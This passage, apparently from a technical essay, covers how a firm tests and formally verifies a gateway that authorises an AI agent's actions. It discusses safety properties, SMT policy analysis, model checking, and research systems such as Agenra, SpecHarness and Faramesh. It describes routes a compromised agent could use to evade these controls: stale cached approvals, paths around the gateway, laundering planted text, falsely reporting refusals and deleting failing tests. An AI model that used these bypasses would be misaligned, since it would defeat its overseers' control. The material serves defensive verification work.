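| 4 | No approval record names the dispatcher as approver | Try to approve through every interface with the dispatcher's credentials, then search the records |
| 5 | At most 20 Tier 1 actions take effect in any 60 minutes | Have each dispatcher make ten restarts at 12:59 and try another at 13:01; the gateway must refuse both extra ones |
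| 6 | The gateway applies only the current policy, signed by both owners | Offer it a policy with one signature and last year's policy with two |
| 7 | The target issues a signed receipt within a minute of every effect | Compare the receipts with the target's own state; then block one receipt and see whether an alarm follows |
| 8 | No Tier 2 or 3 effect occurs while the gateway cannot reach the approval service | Approve a deployment, disconnect the service and present the approval |

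The invariant about protected records concerns rights rather than events. A right that violates it can go unused for months, so a clean log does not confirm that the invariant holds.

The invariant about outages also blocks some harmless actions. If a colleague approved a deployment minutes before the approval service failed, the gateway still blocks it because it cannot check whether anyone has since withdrawn the approval.

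### What a gateway can enforce by watching one run

A gateway can check each request as it arrives, but it has no information about what the dispatcher will do next or would have done with other data. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that this kind of monitor, which watches a single run of a program and stops it before a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties. If a run violates a safety property, the violation happens at a definite point, and no later step can undo it.

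An unapproved deployment and the twenty-first restart in an hour are both violations of this kind. But a gateway can enforce a safety property only if it can detect the violating event beforehand and stop it. It cannot stop a change that reaches the database by another route.

No finite record can refute the statement "every approved deployment eventually runs", because a deployment that hasn't run yet could still run tomorrow. The statement is therefore not a safety property. But if the firm requires a receipt or an alarm by 14:10, it knows at 14:10 whether the requirement has failed. Schneider makes the same point about availability, which becomes a safety property once the policy sets a maximum waiting time. This is why the table includes a one-minute limit on receipts.

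Secrecy is harder to test because it depends on differences between runs. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the times of the dispatcher's restarts reveal anything about customer records. The log shows restarts at 02:03 and 02:07, which looks harmless. To find a leak, the firm would have to repeat the run with different records and everything else the same. If the restarts moved to 02:04 and 02:09, their timing would depend on the records. For a program that makes no random choices, the requirement is

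for all runs π and π′, in(π) = in(π′) implies out(π) = out(π′),

where "in" covers all inputs except the secret records and "out" covers everything an outsider can observe. Michael Clarkson and Schneider named requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties in a 2010 paper of that title.

Comparing one pair of runs can reveal a leak, but finding no difference is little evidence that other pairs would also match. A captured dispatcher could also behave well during the test. Forbidding the dispatcher to read any customer records is more practical for the firm. This is stricter than secrecy requires, since a program can read a record without leaking it, but each forbidden read is a single event that the database can refuse.

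### Attempts that must fail

The most direct test uses the dispatcher's real credentials to attempt something an invariant forbids. Test credentials could miss a fault in a permission that only the real account has. The target should be harmless, such as a customer record created for the test, since the attempt will succeed if the limit has failed.

If the dispatcher's key cannot leave its hardware, the tester has to send the request from the dispatcher's machine. A separate program should then read the target and the gateway's log, because a compromised dispatcher could skip the request and falsely report that it was refused.

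*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports several tests of this kind on a prototype gateway for AI agents. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past the check, nor did any of 10,000 calls through a different software library. In another test, 64 workers sent a million copies of one request without causing a second execution. When the gateway timed out or an operator had switched it off, all 200 requests were refused or postponed.

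The tests ran on one machine, against a program that Fatmi had written to reject any call without the gateway's signed permission. They show that this program works, but a real database might accept calls without that permission. The large number of requests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because repeating one request ten thousand times can reveal an intermittent fault but not a route that nobody tried.

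One of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with a perfect record. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ended in an execution without a valid permission. If the gateway had blocked everything it should, coverage would be exactly 1, but he reports 0.9993 in normal operation, or seven unauthorised executions per 10,000 attempts. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. Perhaps his program also counted blocked attempts, but the definition does not include them.

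The duplicate test also depends on a design choice that would not suit every firm. Faramesh identifies duplicates by the digest of the action, so it treats two legitimate refunds of the same amount to the same customer as one refund sent twice, unless the policy allows repeats. The single-use numbers in the illustration distinguish the two refunds.

### Asking about every possible request

A refusal test covers one request, but a solver can cover every request that a set of access rules might receive. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon's cloud division uses for this. Zelkova translates access rules into logical formulas, and a solver then tries to find values that make a formula true or to prove that none exist.

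Suppose an engineer lets the dispatcher write to any file whose name begins with "config-", intending to cover the settings of the billing service. The firm can ask the solver for a request r such that

allowed(r) and changes-protected-record(r).

If the tier policy is in a file called "config-tiers", the solver will return a request to write to that file, even though a tester might never have thought of the name. If the solver finds no such request, none exists under those rules, however many file names are possible.

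The same method can compare two versions of the rules by looking for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer uses Zelkova for such checks, and a team can run them before new rules take effect. Amazon also designed a policy language, Cedar, with such analysis in mind. Cutler and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that they kept the language simple enough for a solver to analyse its rules exactly.

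These tools examine rules, not what happens after a permitted request, so the firm still needs the reachable-set calculation to find the route through the pipeline repository. Ordinary access rules are also stateless, so they cannot express that an approval has already been used.

### Searching sequences of events

The firm uses model checking to test the invariants against sequences of events. It describes the approval process as a small state machine, and a program explores every order in which events can happen. If the program reaches a state that breaks an invariant, it prints the events that led there.

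Suppose the gateway saves a copy of each approval it looks up and uses the copy whenever the approval service is down. An engineer might add this feature to keep deployments running during outages. The model needs only four facts: whether the approval is absent, live, withdrawn or used; whether the gateway has a saved copy; whether the approval service is up; and whether the new version is running. That gives at most 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. The search finds this sequence:

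1. A colleague approves the deployment.
2. The dispatcher presents an altered package. The gateway looks up the approval, saves a copy and refuses the package.
3. The colleague withdraws the approval.
4. The approval service goes down.
5. The dispatcher presents the correct package, and the gateway deploys it on the strength of the saved copy.

A tester could easily miss this fault because it requires a withdrawal, an outage of the approval service, and a copy saved from an earlier lookup. Separate tests of withdrawals and outages would both pass. If the service is up, the gateway detects the withdrawal and refuses. If the service is down and the gateway has no saved copy, it also refuses.

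The search can record which of the 32 states it has visited, so it covers sequences of any length. But it checks only the model, not the gateway itself. If the engineer who wrote the model did not know about the saved copies, the search would find nothing wrong.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) reduces this gap by using the same code for the search and the live check. Agenra is a policy language for AI agents, with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. In the main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public part of a private report once. The task takes six events: reading the report, extracting its public part, looking up Alice's record, taking the address from it, getting approval and sending the message.

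| Maximum events | Messages allowed | Sequences examined | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 66,575 | 0.8 s | No violation |
| 8 | 1 | 12,334,711 | 154 s | No violation |
| 8 | 2 | 12,334,747 | 159 s | A second message |

When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit to two messages, the search found a way to send the second, and the same calls worked on the real tools. Search time grows quickly because the search does not merge repeated states. Adding two events multiplied the number of sequences by 185. At that rate, a search of ten events would take about eight hours and would still miss an attack that needs eleven.

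### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

A proof can cover sequences of every length. Let Π be the set of approvals that someone has issued in a task, and U the set of those already used. Before a protected tool runs, Agenra requires a matching approval that is in Π but not in U, and adds it to U. No later step removes an approval from U, even if the call fails, so the same approval cannot authorize a second call.

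Shivakumar and colleagues give this overall argument in prose, but they use Lean, the proof checker Santos-Grueiro also used, to check the functions that match an approval and use it up. Those functions are part of the running program, whereas the Lean proofs for commit-time authorization concern a separate model.

| What Lean checks | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|
| The functions that match an approval and use it up before the tool runs | Only the proper reviewer can issue approvals |
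| An argument came from the operation that the policy names | Each tool declares all the data it uses |
| The search finds every violation in its model, up to the length limit | The model includes everything that the tools and reviewers can do |
| A certified policy change keeps every earlier workflow | The tools and services respond in the same way under both policies |

The owner must also trust the Python code around the Lean program. The Python code translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and then runs the tool. If it ran a different call from the one Lean had checked, the proofs would still be correct but the firm would have no protection. The proofs also assume that Agenra handles calls one at a time.

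Two failures in Shivakumar and colleagues' tests show how much depends on the right-hand column. In one test, a tool that handled several deletions at once declared fewer than it performed, and Agenra let an undeclared deletion through. The other failure was in the policy, which at first required the message to Alice to contain public information but didn't require that information to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls recorded in earlier trials, this policy admitted five whose text came from another source, while a simpler handwritten check refused all five. They then added a rule about where the text must come from, which also stopped these calls. However, an agent can still pass an attacker's text through the operation that extracts the public part, and the new rule will accept the result unless the policy also restricts what goes into that operation.

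Agenra assumes an attacker who can plant text and influence every call the agent proposes, but who cannot alter the checking program or the policy. It protects the program and policy with a Python feature that does not isolate them from other code in the same process. The firm would therefore have to run Agenra in the gateway, not the dispatcher, for the proofs to be useful.

### The route around the gateway

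A perfect gateway gives no protection on a route that avoids it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, turn this into a condition that an owner can check. Their system, SpecHarness, compares an AI agent's actions and results with written instructions. It claims to prevent an action only if every available path to an equivalent effect is either governed or denied. If a is the action and π a path to the same effect, the condition is

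for every π with the same effect as a, Governed(π, a) or Denied(π).

"Governed" means that the rules for that action apply to the path. In the illustration, the condition fails for deletions as long as one approval is enough to deploy a service that can delete customers. Restoring a backup from before some customers joined would have the same effect as deleting them, so the firm has to govern or deny that path too.

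Li and colleagues ran 1,628 tests against the paths they hoped to govern. None of the 880 attempts with direct access, malformed requests, or misused or outdated tokens succeeded, so these tests alone would have revealed no bypasses. All 11 successful bypasses were among the 748 tests of less direct routes, and four of them came from the 132 tests in which the agent used another program.

The researchers withdrew their claim of prevention for every path with an unresolved bypass. In one of their two benchmarks, SpecHarness could then prevent violations of 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements. For the other 140, it checked the result afterwards, which is acceptable if a report is in the wrong format but too late if a database has been deleted. The claim also covers only paths on the researchers' map of the agent's tools and programs, so an unmapped connection could still allow a bypass.

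Fatmi makes the stronger claim that any system with reliable, repeatable authorisation that nobody can bypass must have one mandatory boundary between the agent's reasoning and its actions. In his proof sketch, he writes that "non-bypassability requires a single mediation point on the execution path."

This claim is false if it means one shared checkpoint. When the production servers and the database each check the approvers' signatures themselves, every path has a check, but the two share no checkpoint. Fatmi allows for this elsewhere by letting tools include an equivalent check of their own. If he means only that each path needs a check, the claim is true but much weaker.

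A second result in the paper is that nobody can bypass the boundary if and only if it is on the path of every action with an effect. This is almost the same as Fatmi's earlier definition of correct placement, so it cannot help an owner find a forgotten script that still has a database password. Li and colleagues' condition is also a definition, but they listed paths and tried to break the condition.

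A gateway cannot fully enforce Fatmi's formal rule, which requires a system to carry out an action if and only if the boundary permits it. The gateway can block actions the boundary does not permit, but a captured dispatcher can still withhold an approved deployment.

A shared gateway still has practical advantages. The limit of 20 restarts an hour applies across all services, so the restarts have to be counted in one place. A few people can also review one small gateway more easily than separate checks in a dozen targets. Fatmi's requirement that the gateway write each action in a standard form is useful too. If the policy restricts deployments to "production", it must also apply to a request that says "prod", and the firm's refusal tests should try both names.

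### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test can pass even when the limit it checks is broken, because the gateway may refuse the request for another reason. Suppose a tester saves one of the dispatcher's 15-minute tokens in a script that requests an unapproved deletion every night. The gateway refuses each request because the token has expired. If someone accidentally removes the approval check, the test will still pass, and the firm will believe that its customer records are safe.

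A pair of requests can show whether the gateway refused an action because it lacked approval or for another reason, such as an expired token. The script first asks to delete a test record without approval, and the gateway must refuse. Two colleagues then approve the deletion, the script sends the same request with the same token, and the gateway must carry it out. If the token had expired, the second request would also fail, and the tester would know that the first refusal didn't prove the approval check works. Only the approval should differ between the two requests, so that nothing else can explain the different results. The gateway should also record which check caused each refusal.

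Li and colleagues applied a broader version of this to the checks in SpecHarness. They tested each of 278 candidate checks on an average of two cases that it should accept, three violations, one malformed or missing input and one failure of the check's own machinery. Only 250 qualified to block an agent's work. When the researchers let unqualified checks block work as well, the share of runs that SpecHarness wrongly accepted fell from 6.9% to 5.7%. But it also preserved only 90.3% of the tasks that agents had completed correctly without it, down from 96.8%. The worse system would have looked safer if the researchers had measured only wrong acceptances.

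Agenra's search has a similar safeguard. If it finds neither a violation nor a useful result, it reports the policy as "vacuous" instead of safe. In the example with Alice, this happened when Shivakumar and colleagues limited the search to four or five events, which is too few to send any message. A policy that refuses everything would get the same verdict.

The other remedy is to remove a check on purpose and see whether its test fails. For example, a tester might test whether approvals can be reused by deploying version 4.2 and immediately presenting the same approval again. The gateway refuses, so the test passes. But the approval also requires version 4.1 to be running, which is no longer true. The gateway therefore still refuses when the tester removes the check on single-use numbers, and the test passes even though the check it was meant to test is gone.

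This is why the test in the table returns to version 4.1 first. When the tester presents the original approval again at 14:10, it has not expired, and the package, target and running version all match. The only reason left to refuse it is that its number has already been used. If that check were removed, version 4.2 would start and the test would fail, as it should.

Shivakumar and colleagues did this systematically by making 67 small changes to policies. Seven of the altered policies were invalid. Of the other 60, five allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked useful work, two did both, and 31 left the search's result unchanged. When the result is unchanged, the change may be harmless or the search may not cover the altered rule, so someone has to look at each case.

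The firm should remove checks only in a test copy of the gateway, because an attacker could find and use a production switch that turns off the approval check.

### Testing again after every change

A test result applies to the permissions in force when the test ran. Even a change that only adds permissions can have surprising effects. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example, an agent may delete A once and B once. The system uses the first permission on its list that fits and is not used up. The first permission covers B, and the second covers A. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either A or B. If the agent now deletes A first, the system uses up the extended permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent can instead delete A twice, which nobody intended.

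Agenra checks whether every sequence of requests that worked under the old rules still works under the new ones. Checking each request separately would miss the problem, because the new rules still allow the deletion of A and of B. In a set of 51 rule changes, 21 met this standard, and Agenra certified all of those and none of the other 30. The check usually took about a tenth of a second in the cases that Shivakumar and colleagues timed. They wrote all 51 changes themselves, so the result does not show how often the check would succeed on changes that real firms make.

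They also tried a change from Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its free allowance from five messages to ten. With two chats to choose from, there are 63 possible sequences of up to five messages and 2,047 of up to ten, counting the empty one. All 63 still worked, and Agenra certified the change. Dyad gives back part of the allowance when a message fails and Agenra does not, so the certificate covers only successful messages.

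After a change, the firm has to rerun both the requests that must succeed and those that must fail, because a change can keep every required workflow and still allow something forbidden. Four of the changes did this in a separate comparison of eight policies.

It also needs a way to detect outdated results. In SpecHarness, Li and colleagues store each result with the versions of everything it depended on. They made 248 changes to files, settings and other dependencies after SpecHarness had checked them. With version tracking, SpecHarness rejected every outdated result. Without it, the agent could still use an outdated result to finish its task in all 248 cases.

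The firm can do the same by storing each test result with digests of the permissions, the tier policy and the gateway's code. A change to any of them makes the result invalid until the test runs again. Solver checks and the reachable-set calculation can run on the proposed permissions before they take effect. Refusal tests need the real system, so the firm should run them immediately after the change and undo the change if any test fails. Some changes happen outside the firm's control, such as a cloud provider adding a feature to an existing permission, so the tests should also run every night. The dispatcher must not be able to change or delete the tests or their results, because an attacker who controlled it could remove a test that would fail.
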